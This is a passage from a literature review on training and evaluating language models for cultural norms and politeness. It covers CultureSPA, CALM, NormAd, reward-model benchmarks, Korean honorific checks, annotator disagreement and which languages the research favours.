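*Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Leng and colleagues, 2024) introduces CultureSPA, which fine-tunes a model on its own answers and needs no larger model. The researchers had Llama 3 8B write about 13,000 questions in the style of the World Values Survey. The model answered each one without any cultural instruction, then again as a person from each of 18 countries. The researchers kept the answers that changed, on the theory that these best reflect what the model has learned about a country, and fine-tuned the model on the resulting 62,127 examples.

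Training raised the model's average match with real survey answers from 66.22 to 67.29 on a scale from 0 to 100. Asking the original model, without this training, to consider how a country relates to other cultures gave a slightly higher score of 67.50. With the most elaborate prompt, training raised the score from 67.66 to 69.11.

Xu, Leng and colleagues also compared one model for all 18 countries with a separate model for each. The joint model scored 67.29 and the separate models averaged 66.75, but the separate models scored higher when the researchers used only a fifth of the data. The differences are small and don't suggest that learning many cultures at once seriously harms performance, at least when the prompt names the country.

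Developers could adapt CultureSPA to manners. They could ask a model to decline an invitation, once with an instruction to write as a Japanese employee and once without, and then train it on the replies that the instruction changed. This might make the model's existing knowledge of Japanese manners easier to use, but it could also reinforce its stereotypes.

### CALM and its three kinds of expert

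The methods so far mainly change the training data. *CALM* (Shen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) also changes the model's structure by adding modules for culture to Qwen3 32B.

CALM first splits its representation of a text into three streams. One carries the subject matter. The "explicit" stream covers idioms, honorifics and titles, and learns by filling in masked examples of them. The "latent" stream covers tone, formality and indirectness, and learns by classifying the style and values of sentences.

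A contrastive loss then pulls together texts from the same culture and pushes apart texts from different ones. CALM applies it separately to the explicit and latent streams:

loss = −log [ exp(sim(i, j) / τ) / (exp(sim(i, j) / τ) + Σ exp(sim(i, k) / τ)) ]

Texts i and j have similar content and come from the same culture, while each text k comes from a different culture. The function sim measures similarity, with a maximum of 1, and τ controls how sharply the loss responds to differences in similarity. Suppose two Japanese refusals have a similarity of 0.8, and an American refusal has a similarity of 0.7 to the first. With τ at 0.07, as in the study, the loss is 0.21. If training lowers the American refusal's similarity to 0.3, the loss falls below 0.001.

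Next, CALM groups each stream into clusters and connects the latent clusters to the explicit ones. This lets it associate an indirect tone with the honorifics that often accompany that tone. The result goes to twelve small networks called experts, in three pools of four. Each expert scores the inputs and processes those it scores highest.

| Pool | Theory behind it | What it should handle |
|---|---|---|
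| Contextuality | Hall | How much speakers leave unsaid |
| Interpersonality | Brown and Levinson | Directness, hedging, distance and power |
| Normativity | Hofstede, and Schwartz's theory of values | Taboos, formality and what counts as appropriate |

CALM merges the experts' outputs with the earlier features into a single representation of the culture. It uses this representation to generate a prompt for itself and then an answer. Another module estimates the culture from the answer. If the estimate is too far from the original representation, CALM revises the representation and answers once more.

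The interpersonality pool is the closest thing in any of these systems to a built-in theory of politeness, but the contrastive loss may work against it. A Japanese refusal to a boss and one to a friend have similar content and the same culture label, so the loss can pull their representations together, even though a polite writer needs to know how they differ.

Shen and colleagues tested CALM only on classification. It had to judge whether statements about cultures were true, identify values, and detect hate speech and stereotypes. On hate speech, it agreed with raters from five English-speaking countries 83.7% of the time, compared with 78.2% for GPT-4. On true-or-false statements, its F1 score was 89.1%, below GPT-4's 93.1%.

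The researchers attribute the results to the design rather than the size of the underlying model, but the score on the true-or-false test fell to 78.1% when they used Llama 3.1 8B instead of Qwen3 32B. The design does seem to contribute, since merging the three pools into one lowered the score from 89.1% to 82.9%. Removing the latent stream, which covers tone and indirectness, lowered the score by only 1.3 points. That makes sense because the test asks about festivals and marriage customs, which a model can answer without knowing how to be tactful.

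The approaches differ more in their data than in what they tested:

| Approach | Data | Training | Cultures | Main result | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CulturePark | Role-play by GPT-3.5 | SFT, one model per culture | 8 | Beat GPT-4 at content moderation in 5 cultures | Classification and survey answers |
| CLCA | Role-play by Llama 3.1 70B, with intentions | SFT on two tasks | 5 | KL divergence fell from 0.601 to 0.511 at best | Survey answers |
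| CultureSPA | The model's own answers | SFT, one joint model | 18 | Match rose from 66.22 to 67.29 | Survey answers |
| PRISM-X | Ratings by people | DPO, pooled or individual | People from 52 countries in the test | Individual version added little | Live conversations, for overall preference |
| Community Alignment | Choices between deliberately varied replies | A dataset for preference training | 5 | Varied replies made values learnable in related experiments | Values in written replies |
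| CALM | Text with culture labels | Contrastive and task losses | Up to 193 countries, depending on the test | Beat GPT-4 on hate speech but not on cultural facts | Classification |

PRISM-X comes closest to testing how a model speaks, but its participants could have preferred a reply for its length, content or flattery. A researcher could test CLCA or CALM on the refusals from Takahashi and Beebe's questionnaire and count the apologies. That would reveal more about manners than another survey score.

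### Instructions written where people will use them

All of this assumes that developers can collect or generate suitable examples for each culture. *Culture, Language, and Generative Language Models*, an opinion piece in Communications of the ACM, argues that developers should write training instructions to fit the culture where people will use the model. Nearly everyone agrees that speakers should be honest, relevant and considerate, but cultures balance these aims differently. For example, "Get the notes for me" is an acceptable request in some places, while people elsewhere expect "Could I borrow the notes from you?"

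According to the article, a model with enough text has access to both conventions, and fine-tuning largely determines which one it uses. Most instruction datasets in other languages are automatic translations, almost always from North American English, so they keep the American way of asking and answering. The article therefore recommends that communities of speakers write their own instructions, especially for smaller languages, and notes that a good set will outlast most models. It also suggests turning general principles of conversation into adjustable "cultural parameters".

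The article reports no experiments, but the findings of *Lost in Literalism* and the high cultural content of Aya support its main point. Translated data still has some use, since Sahu and colleagues' markers helped even on translated English prompts. The intensifier study also gives reason to doubt that a few parameters would be enough, because "quite" differed in meaning.

Communications of the ACM adds that fine-tuning generally can't be undone, so developers should document where their instructions came from and release open models both with and without alignment training. The warning may overstate the loss, because Zahraei and colleagues found evidence that local opinions can survive in a model's internal probabilities.

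Local authorship also doesn't remove the averaging problem unless the writers record who is speaking to whom.

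## How can anyone tell whether a model has learned a norm?

Researchers have tested most multicultural models on survey answers or classification, which reveal little about how they would turn down a dinner invitation. Poor tests also limit training, because an objective can only reward what a label, classifier or judge detects.

Suppose a Korean employee asks a model to decline a department head's invitation to dinner on Friday. The model writes *Joesonghajiman geumyoireneun mot gamnida* ("I'm sorry, but I can't come on Friday"). The reply includes an apology and a verb ending formal enough for a boss, but the refusal is flat and gives no reason. Korean speakers tend to avoid direct rejections because they are considered impolite, according to *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026). A more tactful employee might write *Joesonghajiman geumyoireneun seonyagi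 isseoseo chamseogi eoryeoul geot gatseumnida* ("I'm sorry, but I have a prior engagement on Friday, so it may be difficult for me to attend").

If 90% of Korean speakers prefer the tactful reply, a reward model trained on their choices learns a reward difference of log(0.9 / 0.1), or 2.20, in favour of that reply. If an automated judge supplies the labels instead and reverses a fifth of those choices at random, only 74% of the labels favour the tactful reply, and the difference falls to 1.05. A judge that checks only for an apology and a formal verb ending can't tell the replies apart, so the difference is 0 and training favours neither. If that judge also scores short replies higher, training will favour the flat one.

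Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, found evidence of this dependence. In their benchmark, CARB, a reward model has to pick the one culturally fitting answer out of four, for ten cultures. They trained the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model with each of 17 reward models. The reward models' CARB scores explained more than 60% of the variation in how well the trained models did on cultural tests, while their scores on a general multilingual benchmark explained less than 10%.

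Rewording an answer or deleting the name of the culture also changed weaker reward models' scores more than getting the cultural content wrong did. CARB covers facts, values, safety and idioms rather than politeness, but this weakness would probably matter more for politeness, since a refusal seldom names the culture whose norms it follows.

### One refusal, four instruments

| Instrument | What it would record for the flat refusal | Good at catching | Likely to miss |
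|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Nothing, because the model only picks from a list | Whether the model recognises a better reply | What the model writes by itself |
| Count of markers | One apology | Missing apologies and hedges | Bluntness elsewhere in the sentence |
| Automated judge | Probably "polite", unless told to look for a reason | Problems with the message as a whole | Hints, and norms the judge doesn't know |
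| Native speakers' ratings | Probably "too abrupt for a boss" | How the message comes across | Which words caused the impression |

Multiple-choice questions are common in tests of pragmatics, according to *Pragmatics in the Era of Large Language Models*, a survey of the datasets by Ma, Li and colleagues (2025). They are easy to score, but the results depend on how plausible the wrong answers are. If the other options in the Korean example were insults, a model could pick the tactful reply without knowing the norm. *Beyond Understanding* (2025), a study of idioms and proverbs, deals with this by changing a single detail of the correct explanation to make a wrong one.

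Even a multiple-choice test with better wrong answers doesn't show what a model would write. *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (2026) tested 18 open models on myths. The models picked the right answer from ten options 67% of the time but produced it in free writing only 26% of the time. Sieker and Zarrieß found that models can be better at judging language than producing it, or the reverse, so a score for one can't replace a score for the other.

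Counting markers examines the model's own writing, and anyone can check the count. But Sakai and colleagues' measure, markers per 100 words, would wrongly rank the flat Korean reply above the tactful one. In English translation, the flat reply has one marker ("sorry") in 8 words, or 12.5 per 100. The tactful reply has two ("sorry" and "may be difficult") in 19 words, or 10.5 per 100. It also gives a reason, which makes it politer but lowers its score by making it longer. A model rewarded for density could therefore learn to leave out reasons, while rewarding the total number of markers could teach it to apologise repeatedly. The speech-act coding that Tenzer and colleagues used for Japanese emails records more, but a trained native speaker had to apply it.

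An automated judge can assess the whole message, but only for what its instructions cover. Polite Guard, which rates general politeness, passed many replies that broke *taarof*. A judge may also lack information that people have. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.6 Luna to sort remarks by Brown and Levinson's strategies. On feedback from Zhao and Hawkins's study, the model recognised all 31 blunt remarks but only 1 of 14 off-record hints. The human annotators had known what the speaker really thought, but the judge didn't have that information. Without it, "It was interesting" could be either a hint that the speaker disliked the recital or an ordinary compliment.

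Model judges are also less reliable in some languages than in others. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes a study of Indian languages that measured agreement between people and a model judge on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement averaged 0.49 for comparing two answers and 0.31 for scoring one at a time, and was especially low in Bengali. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges agreed with one another particularly poorly about cultural sensitivity, so using a panel of models may not fix the problem.

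Native speakers are the best authority on how a message comes across, but a single overall rating reveals little about why. Tenzer and colleagues' raters answered questions about politeness, directness and formality almost interchangeably. It may help to grade distinct qualities separately. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) had people grade answers separately for factual accuracy, richness, language quality and pragmatic proficiency. Graded this way, the Korean reply could get full marks for grammar and few for tact.

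People are too slow and expensive to mark every reply during training, so a developer will usually need a cheaper scoring method for the reward. The final test should use a different method, because if both use the same one, a higher score may only show that the model has learned what that method tends to score highly.

### NormAd and the missing rule

Rao, Yerukola and colleagues (2025), in *NORMAD*, tested whether models can apply etiquette from 75 countries. Their benchmark has 2,633 short stories that don't mention where they take place. In one, Sarah eats with her left hand at a friend's house, and the model must say whether this was acceptable. The answer is yes, no or neutral, and the prompt gives one of three levels of context:

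- The country: India.
- The country and a value: India, and respect for traditional cleanliness and hygiene.
- The rule itself: avoid eating food with your left hand.

The norms come from the Cultural Atlas, an Australian educational resource based on interviews with people from each community, and GPT-4 turned the norms into stories. A model that is given the rule behind a story only needs to apply it, whereas one given just the country must have learned the rule already.

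The newest scores come from *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant* (Singh, Pathak and colleagues, 2026), which used a corrected version of the benchmark with 2,615 stories.

| | Rule | Country and value | Country only |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95.6% | 91.6% | not tested |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 92.8% | 71.5% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 89.5% | 62.6% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4, original version | 87.6% | 62% | 51% |
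| Mistral 7B, original version | 81.8% | 59% | 56% |

When given the rule, models now do almost as well as people. With less context, they seem to have improved surprisingly little since GPT-4, which may have had an advantage because it wrote the stories. The human figures are also rough. Two Indian graduate students judged 480 stories with the rule provided. For the middle column, three students each from India, China and South Korea judged only 12 stories about their own country.

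Singh and colleagues show that much of the remaining gap comes from the "neutral" stories, which make up 30% of the benchmark. Rao and colleagues created these by pairing each story with a rule from a different part of the world, so that the two would be unrelated. In one, a guest greets her host and thanks her before leaving, while the rule is about dressing neatly, so the right answer is "neutral." When the prompt gives only a country, in this case Peru, the model never sees the rule and can't tell that it is irrelevant.

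At the country-only level, Gemini 3.8 Flash got none of the neutral stories right and GPT-5.6 Luna got 1%. Leaving those stories out raises their scores to about 94% and 80%. So Gemini seems to have learned most of the etiquette in the benchmark, while GPT-5.6 has a real weakness, since it accepted 38% of the violations. A developer who used the full country-only score as a reward would train the model to guess "neutral" when the reasons for that label aren't in its input.

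The gap in the middle column is harder to dismiss. When given a country and a value, the students got about 92% of the neutral stories right, and Gemini got 15%. The low score is partly due to the prompt, which offers "neither" as an option without defining it. Adding a definition raised seven models' average accuracy on neutral stories from 14% to 50%, but lowered their accuracy on the other stories by 13 points.

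A yes-or-no test also can't show how strongly people feel. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compared survey ratings from more than 25,000 people in 90 societies with estimates of the average ratings by GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Participants rated 15 behaviours, such as talking, flirting and reading a newspaper, in ten situations each. The models predicted differences between societies that were less than half as large as the real ones.

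The models were also poor at predicting which societies would be stricter. Their correlations with the survey averaged between 0.23 and 0.33 and were highest for kissing and flirting. Prompting in the local language helped a little, but no model reproduced the real difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, even in Arabic. A model could therefore do well on NormAd's yes-or-no stories and still rate a mild lapse in one country and a serious lapse in another as about equally bad.

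NormAd tests models' judgment rather than their writing. *Cultural Compass* (2026) comes closer to testing writing by checking models' free replies against NormAd's norms. Gemini 2 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o all broke some of these norms, but they did so less often for Western countries such as the United States and Sweden than for China or South Korea.

### Checking Korean verb endings

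Honorifics are the easiest part of politeness for a program to check. *LoCar*, the study of Korean in-car assistants, tested the three speech levels most common in modern conversation. "I can't go" is *mot ga* in the casual *hae* style, *mot gayo* in the everyday polite *haeyo* style, and *mot gamnida* in the formal *hapsyo* style. The researchers told each assistant which style to use and had other models judge whether it complied.

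The judges often confused the two polite styles, so a rule first checks the ending of every sentence. A reply fails if any sentence has an ending from another style. Otherwise, the model judge decides. The table shows how often three of the judges agreed with the majority of three human annotators.

| Judge | *Haeyo*, model alone | *Haeyo*, with rule | *Hapsyo*, model alone | *Hapsyo*, with rule |
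|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 75% | 93% | 48% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82% | 93% | 81% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 84% | 93% | 78% | 87% |

The perfect scores come from only 54 replies, and the human annotators disagreed about 14 of those. But the improvement appeared in all eight judges the researchers tried, so the rule helps.

The assistants mixed up *haeyo* and *hapsyo* too. If a developer had used GPT-5 mini alone as the reward for formal speech, about half the labels would have been wrong, and training might have made the confusion worse. A better reward would use the two-step check, giving zero to any reply with a wrong ending and the judge's score to the rest. This takes little enough compute to run on every reply, and a reply with a wrong ending can't earn a reward by swaying the judge.

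The rule makes mistakes even in Korean. The ending *-da* occurs in both casual and formal speech, so the rule accepts plain *mot ganda* as formal, and the judge has to catch the error. The rule would also reject a formal message that correctly quotes a friend's casual remark. Other languages need other checks, such as a dictionary lookup for Javanese speech levels.

More importantly, the rule checks whether a model used the level it was given. *LoCar* assigned the levels at random, so a model could get full marks without being able to choose the level that suits a department head.

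Checking verb endings can't detect indirectness, because the flat Korean refusal and the tactful one both end in *-mnida*. Searching for softening phrases is also unreliable, since "it may be difficult" can be a refusal in one message and an honest estimate in another. A hint can also omit part of the message. Li and colleagues had a model rewrite remarks from a party game as hints while keeping the meaning, and both of their human reviewers thought it had succeeded in only 1 of 13 cases.

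A reward for indirectness might have to depend on a message's effect instead of its wording. For example, a developer could show a reply to a dinner invitation to a reader who doesn't know what the writer intended, and ask whether the writer is coming. If the reply is a good indirect refusal, the reader will answer no even though the reply doesn't contain the word. If the reader is another model, though, its mistakes will affect the reward, and in *PILAPS* several models did only moderately better than chance at telling an indirect yes from an indirect no.

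### Several right answers

*Culturally-Aware Conversations* (Havaldar, Rai and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark designed specifically for style. In its framework, the right style depends on the situation, the relationship between the speakers, and their culture. The Korean refusal would fall under "declining an invitation", "employee to boss" and "Korea", and changing any one of these could change the best wording.

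With the help of four professors who study culture, the researchers chose six situations in which cultures differ, each with its own scale of style. The scale for offering food runs from insisting to yielding, and the scale for talking about one's achievements runs from pride to shame. They paired each situation with eight relationships, such as husband and wife, neighbours, or boss and employee. For each of the 48 combinations, OpenAI's o3 wrote an opening line and five replies with the same content in different styles. For example, someone who has failed an exam might say that it led to "a superior study routine" or that it was a reminder to work harder.

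Three people from each of eight countries then picked the most appropriate reply. Havaldar and colleagues didn't treat the average as the only right answer. They numbered the replies along the scale and accepted a range around the mean:

accepted range = mean ± 0.674 × standard deviation

If the choices followed a bell curve, this range would cover the middle half of them. The researchers round its ends to whole numbers. If three Koreans choose replies 1, 2 and 3, all three replies count as correct.

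The five models Havaldar and colleagues tested, including GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, chose an accepted reply 64% of the time on average for the United States and the Netherlands, 53% for Korea and 49% for India. The researchers conclude that models adapt best to Western norms, but the scores are hard to interpret without knowing how often a guess would be right. A random guess succeeds 60% of the time when the accepted range covers three of the five replies, but 20% of the time when all three annotators agree on one. Models could therefore score higher for a country just because its annotators disagreed more.

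The range can also exclude answers that native speakers gave. If the three annotators choose replies 1, 3 and 5, the accepted range is 2 to 4, which excludes two of their three choices and includes two replies that nobody picked. The method works when people differ only slightly from a typical style, but not when some think modesty is required and others think it sounds false, because a reply halfway between may satisfy neither group.

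Even so, the design is closer than a list of cultural facts to what a trainer of polite models needs, because it keeps the content fixed while varying the style and records who is speaking to whom. The obvious next steps are to recruit more annotators, have them judge replies in their own languages rather than only in English, and let models write their own replies.

### Is any test culturally neutral?

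Cha and colleagues (2025) argue in *Culture is Everywhere* that cultural assumptions enter every choice an evaluator makes, even in tests that aren't supposed to be about culture. One such choice is what to test. In Korea, an email to a superior often opens with a remark about the season or the weather, but English-based tests of email writing rarely look for one. A judge with an English rubric might even mark it down as padding.

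Test designers also have to choose how to score answers. Oh and colleagues cite research in which Chinese and Japanese raters favoured the middle of a scale, while Americans readily gave high marks. If American raters give a good email 6 out of 7 and Japanese raters give an equally good one 5, the model will seem worse at Japanese even though only the raters' habits differ. The language and setting of a test also matter. A chatbot's Korean answer that starts with "Good question!" may be grammatical but sound odd because it follows an English habit. A test that scores only the information in the answer won't detect this.

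AlKhamissi and colleagues, who examined 20 benchmarks from an anthropological perspective, make similar criticisms. They fault NormAd for relying on a few annotators to represent a culture, reducing judgments to fixed categories, and treating the majority's answer as the truth. Oddly, they don't fault it for equating cultures with countries, although it assigns every norm to a country and its creators acknowledge that the Cultural Atlas records only each country's dominant culture.

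The general argument is convincing, but it doesn't follow that every cultural assumption distorts every result. Raters in different countries use scales differently, which spoils comparisons between countries but matters much less when the same Japanese raters score two versions of an email. Asking people which of two replies is better avoids most of the problem and produces the kind of data that preference training uses. Cultural bias in the choice of what to test is harder to correct, because researchers who have never written to a Korean boss may not know that the email should mention the weather. That is a good reason to have native speakers help design the test as well as mark the answers.

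### When native speakers disagree

Annotators sometimes disagree only because the question is unclear. In *LoCar*'s first round of annotation, people disagreed about 696 of 1,908 items, mainly because the definitions were ambiguous. The researchers dropped the affected items, rewrote the guidelines and asked annotators to explain their answers in more detail. Written explanations show whether two people are applying different norms or just imagining different bosses.

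Small panels can also give the wrong verdict by chance. If 70% of Korean speakers would accept a reply, a majority of three randomly chosen raters will reject it 22% of the time. With 25 raters, the risk is about 2%. Most of the studies in this field that use three annotators per country have too few to distinguish a contested norm from an unlucky sample of raters.

Where the disagreement is real, AlKhamissi and colleagues want benchmarks to record it instead of treating it as noise. Preference training can use this record. If 60% of raters prefer one reply, keeping every vote gives a reward difference of 0.41, whereas keeping only the majority label makes the preference look unanimous. Developers can also check whether age, region or type of workplace explains the split. If older Koreans reject the flat refusal and younger ones don't mind it, the model's context should include the reader's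 age.

Raters will still disagree in some cases, and a vote on the best reply may then be the wrong guide. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a breezy refusal but 30% find it offensive, while a more formal version offends only 2%. For a message to a boss, the formal version is safer even though it loses the vote. Ordinary preference data can't show this, because it records which reply raters preferred but not whether they found the other acceptable. Annotators would also have to say whether sending each reply would be a mistake.

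## Which cultures and language pairs get the attention?

English and Japanese come up most often in this research. Tests exist for other languages, but most are recent and only measure whether a model can recognise a norm. Native speakers who can write and judge a test are easier to find in some languages than in others, and this affects which norms researchers study.

Three studies cover languages with little earlier work on politeness. *BanglaSocialBench* (Sijan, Rifat and colleagues, 2026) tests twelve models on forms of address, kinship and social customs in Bangladesh. *ADAB* (Al-Khalifa, Ghezaiel and colleagues, 2026) labels 10,000 Arabic texts as polite, neutral or impolite. *AfriNORM* (Gali, Belay and colleagues, 2026) contains 65 questions about Yoruba norms.

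Two more studies compare several languages. For *Comparing Styles across Languages*, Havaldar, Pressimone and colleagues (2023) had people rate the politeness of messages between Wikipedia editors. In *No Universal Courtesy*, Mehta, Saxena and colleagues (2026) varied how politely users addressed a model.

The table lists these and 18 other studies of how models handle manners. It leaves out tests of facts and values. An arrow stands for translation.

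| Study | Languages | What was said | Who or what judged | Any training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sakai and colleagues | English and Japanese | Request, objection, refusal | One bilingual coder | No |
| Tenzer and colleagues | English → Japanese | Request, refusal, disagreement, apology, thanks | 50 native speakers | No |
| Havaldar and colleagues, 2023 | English, Spanish, Japanese, Chinese | Messages between editors | Three native speakers per message | Classifier |
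| CoCoA-MT | English → six languages at first, including Japanese | Formal or informal wording | Search for phrases that annotators marked | Yes, in later systems |
| Merx and colleagues | English → more than 50 languages | Translations for a stated purpose | Gemini, checked against native speakers | One small model |
| Zhong and Hachisuka | Chinese and Japanese | Replies to messages | 12 native speakers | Two helper modules |
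| Sekizawa and Yanaka | Japanese | Honorific verbs | Answer key | Yes |
| Miura and colleagues | Japanese | Polite or casual chat | People and automatic measures | Yes |
| *LoCar* | Korean | Speech levels | Models, checked against three people | No |
| Choi | Korean | Honorific errors | Answer key | Error detector |
| Cao and colleagues | English and Mandarin | Hints, indirect answers | Answer key | No |
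| *The Mask of Civility* | Chinese | Mock politeness | Answer key | No |
| *Culturally-Aware Conversations* | English, for eight countries | Offers, refusals, talk of achievements | Three people per country | No |
| Agarwal and colleagues | English, by Indians and Americans | Leave request | Classifier | No |
| Zhao and Hawkins | English | Feedback | 156 people | No |
| Gohari Sadr and colleagues | Persian norms, in English and Persian | Offers, compliments, payment | GPT-4 | Yes |
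| Mehta and colleagues | English, Hindi, Spanish | Users' questions, polite to rude | Automatic tools | No |
| Mukherjee and colleagues | Hindi and Bengali, some from English | Honorifics | GPT-4o | No |
| *VakyArth* | Hindi, Punjabi, Tamil, Malayalam | Indirect refusals, hospitality | Answer key | No |
| Sijan and colleagues | Bangla | Address, requests, refusals, greetings | Answer key by native speakers | No |
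| Farhansyah and colleagues | Javanese, with translation to and from Indonesian | Speech levels | Dictionary labels and a classifier | Classifiers |
| Al-Khalifa and colleagues | Arabic | Comments, posts, reviews | Two linguists | Classifiers |
| Gali and colleagues | Yoruba norms, in English and Yoruba | Greetings, respect, taboos | Answer key by local experts | No |

Thirteen of the 23 studies involve more than one language, and ten of those include English. Five of those ten also include Japanese, which appears in eight studies overall. The only two studies that compare whole workplace emails in two languages both use English and Japanese. A different selection would change these counts, and searching in English misses work published in Japanese or Arabic, but the lean towards English is too strong to be an accident of selection.

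Five studies trained a model to write, and two of those worked only in Japanese. The Arabic, Bangla and Yoruba studies all tested recognition. There seems to be no comparable test for any Indigenous language of the Americas. *Indigenous Languages Spoken in Argentina* (2025), a survey of text and speech resources, cites work on language identification, Guarani translation and Mapudungun data collection. Researchers have to solve these problems before they can test a model's politeness in those languages.

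### Why these languages?

The number of speakers doesn't explain which languages get the attention. Japanese has about 125 million speakers, while Bangla has over 300 million according to Sijan and colleagues, and Arabic has over 400 million according to Al-Khalifa and colleagues. Javanese has about 98 million, not far below Japanese.

Commercial interest probably explains more of the focus on Japanese. Japan has one of the world's largest economies and a long history of trade with the United States, so companies can easily see the value of writing better emails to people there. None of these studies measured the effect of trade or market size, but both English–Japanese email studies use office settings, which would fit this explanation.

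Which languages get studied also depends on the available data and raters. Havaldar and colleagues say they chose their four languages partly because each has plenty of data and current models support it well. They could also hire native speakers through Prolific, a website for recruiting paid study participants. For Arabic, Al-Khalifa and colleagues relied on two members of their own team with doctorates in linguistics. Each labelled about 100 texts a day, and the two then discussed their disagreements by video call. The work took nine months.

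Users may widen the gap by switching to English. *Why Cultural Awareness is Essential for Global AI* (Cohere, 2026) reports a survey of 81 people, 83% of whom had a primary language other than English. Of those, 89.5% said they switched away from it when using AI, mostly to English and mainly to get better answers. A Korean office worker who asks for help in English gives the developer no example of a Korean request. Cohere recruited through social media and research communities, and half the respondents worked in technology or engineering, so the rate among all users could be much lower.

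Researchers also tend to test contrasts that linguists have already documented. In the early 1980s, Blum-Kulka and colleagues started the Cross-Cultural Speech Act Realization Project (CCSARP), which compared how people make requests and apologies. Participants read a short scene and filled in a missing line of dialogue, such as what a student says to a flatmate who has left the kitchen in a mess when the student needs to cook. The researchers coded each answer for directness and mitigation so they could compare languages on the same scale.

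Research on language models still uses much of this method. Takahashi and Beebe used a similar questionnaire for refusals. Juliane House, one of CCSARP's leaders, later helped develop the coding scheme that Tenzer and colleagues used on the emails to a Japanese supervisor. In *Exploring the potential of AI for pragmatics instruction*, Lee and Cook (2024) gave ChatGPT 144 questionnaire items of this kind and found that its apologies were significantly shorter than its requests and refusals.

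CCSARP's choice of languages had less influence. The project began with three varieties of English, Canadian French, Danish, German, Hebrew and Russian, and later added Argentinian Spanish, none of them East Asian languages. Japanese became a standard comparison through other work in the 1980s, including Takahashi and Beebe's study and the arguments of Matsumoto and Ide, so researchers who choose it today have detailed predictions to test. Linguists have also studied politeness in Yoruba, but there are far fewer tests of language models to build on.

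Newer projects often start with the familiar languages and plan to add others later. *NormGenesis* (2025), a method for generating dialogues that follow social norms, focused on East Asian languages and then ran small pilots in Malay and Urdu. Extensions to Arabic and Swahili were planned.

### Is English–Japanese a good test bed?

The best argument for using English and Japanese is that a large difference is easy to detect. A rule of thumb for the number of people needed in each group, for an 80% chance of detecting a difference, is:

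n = 16 × (spread / difference)²

Suppose Japanese writers average 9 politeness markers per 100 words and Americans average 5, with a standard deviation of 3 in each group. A researcher would need only 9 people per group to detect the difference. If the second group averaged 8 instead of 5, the researcher would need 144 per group. Small studies of cultures with similar norms may therefore miss real differences.

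Japanese also suits this research because its verb endings make some politeness mistakes easy to see. Large models handle Japanese well, so if one leaves out an expected apology, weak Japanese is unlikely to be the reason. In a language with little training data, researchers often can't tell whether a model hasn't learned the norm or just lacks the vocabulary.

Relying on a single extreme pair makes politeness look like a line with English at one end and Japanese at the other. In CCSARP's comparison of requests, Argentinian Spanish speakers were the most direct, followed by Hebrew speakers, while Australian English speakers were the least direct. English seems direct next to Japanese but indirect next to Hebrew. A model that learned "English is direct" from the Japanese contrast would apply the wrong norm to an email from Sydney to Tel Aviv.

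The 2023 study by Havaldar and colleagues suggests that there isn't one line. They collected 5,700 messages in each of four languages from the pages where Wikipedia editors discuss articles. Native speakers rated each message from rude to polite. The researchers then trained a model to predict the ratings and measured which words and sentence types affected its predictions.

| Feature | English | Spanish | Chinese | Japanese |
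|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Please" | Not a sign of politeness | Not a sign of politeness | Not a sign of politeness | Polite |
| Yes-or-no questions | Polite | Slightly rude | Rude | Slightly rude |
| Statements of opinion | Slightly rude | Slightly rude | Slightly rude | Not reported as rude |

Japanese differs from the other languages in its use of "please", and English differs in its use of yes-or-no questions. Chinese resembled English and Spanish more than it resembled Japanese in two of the three rows, although the researchers had expected an East–West division and had even built the Spanish word lists from English ones and the Japanese lists from Chinese ones.

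These results come from people arguing about encyclopedia articles, where "please read the archives" is often a rebuke, but "please" may well be polite in an English or Spanish email to a boss. The raters also agreed only weakly (0.19, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

Models can make opposite errors even in languages that all mark respect in their grammar. Bangla has three words for "you". *Apni* is for elders, strangers and people in authority, *tumi* is for peers and others on familiar terms, and *tui* is for close friends, siblings and children. Sijan and colleagues found that models were often too formal, especially when an older person was speaking to a younger one. In Javanese, models tended to be too informal. Making models more formal in every language would help in Javanese but make the Bangla errors worse.

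English–Japanese is a sensible first test of whether a method has any effect, but a method that works there may not work for Korean, Bangla or Hebrew. A second test could use a close pair, such as British and American English, to see whether the method overcorrects. A third could leave English out. Farhansyah and colleagues' work on Javanese and Indonesian shows that this is practical. Indonesian lacks Javanese's explicit system of honorific levels, so a translator from Indonesian into Javanese has to decide how to rank the listener, much as a translator from English into Japanese does.

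### Politeness towards the model

Mehta and colleagues studied English, Hindi and Spanish, but not Japanese or Chinese. Unlike most of the other studies, theirs tests whether a model gives better answers when the user is polite. They released their 1,500 prompts as a dataset called PLUM, with 100 prompts in each of five styles for each language. They sent every prompt to five models under three conditions: with no earlier conversation, after a polite one and after a rude one. This gave 22,500 answers.

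An automatic score from 0 to 1 combined eight measures, including coherence, grammar, toxicity and readability. These are the averages across the five models:

| Style of prompt | English | Hindi | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly ("Could you please help me...") | 0.595 | 0.511 | 0.503 |
| Deferential ("I am sorry to bother you, but...") | 0.598 | 0.547 | 0.522 |
| Challenging ("Seriously? You don't already know...") | 0.599 | 0.517 | 0.589 |
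| Condescending ("You probably do not even understand...") | 0.609 | 0.503 | 0.552 |
| Plain command ("Explain...") | 0.628 | 0.530 | 0.544 |

Mehta and colleagues conclude that courtesy or directness works best in English, deference in Hindi and assertiveness in Spanish. The averages support directness in English but not courtesy, since both polite styles scored below both rude ones. Deference had the highest average in Hindi, but only two of the five models did best with it. The Spanish result is the most consistent, because the challenging style scored highest for every model.

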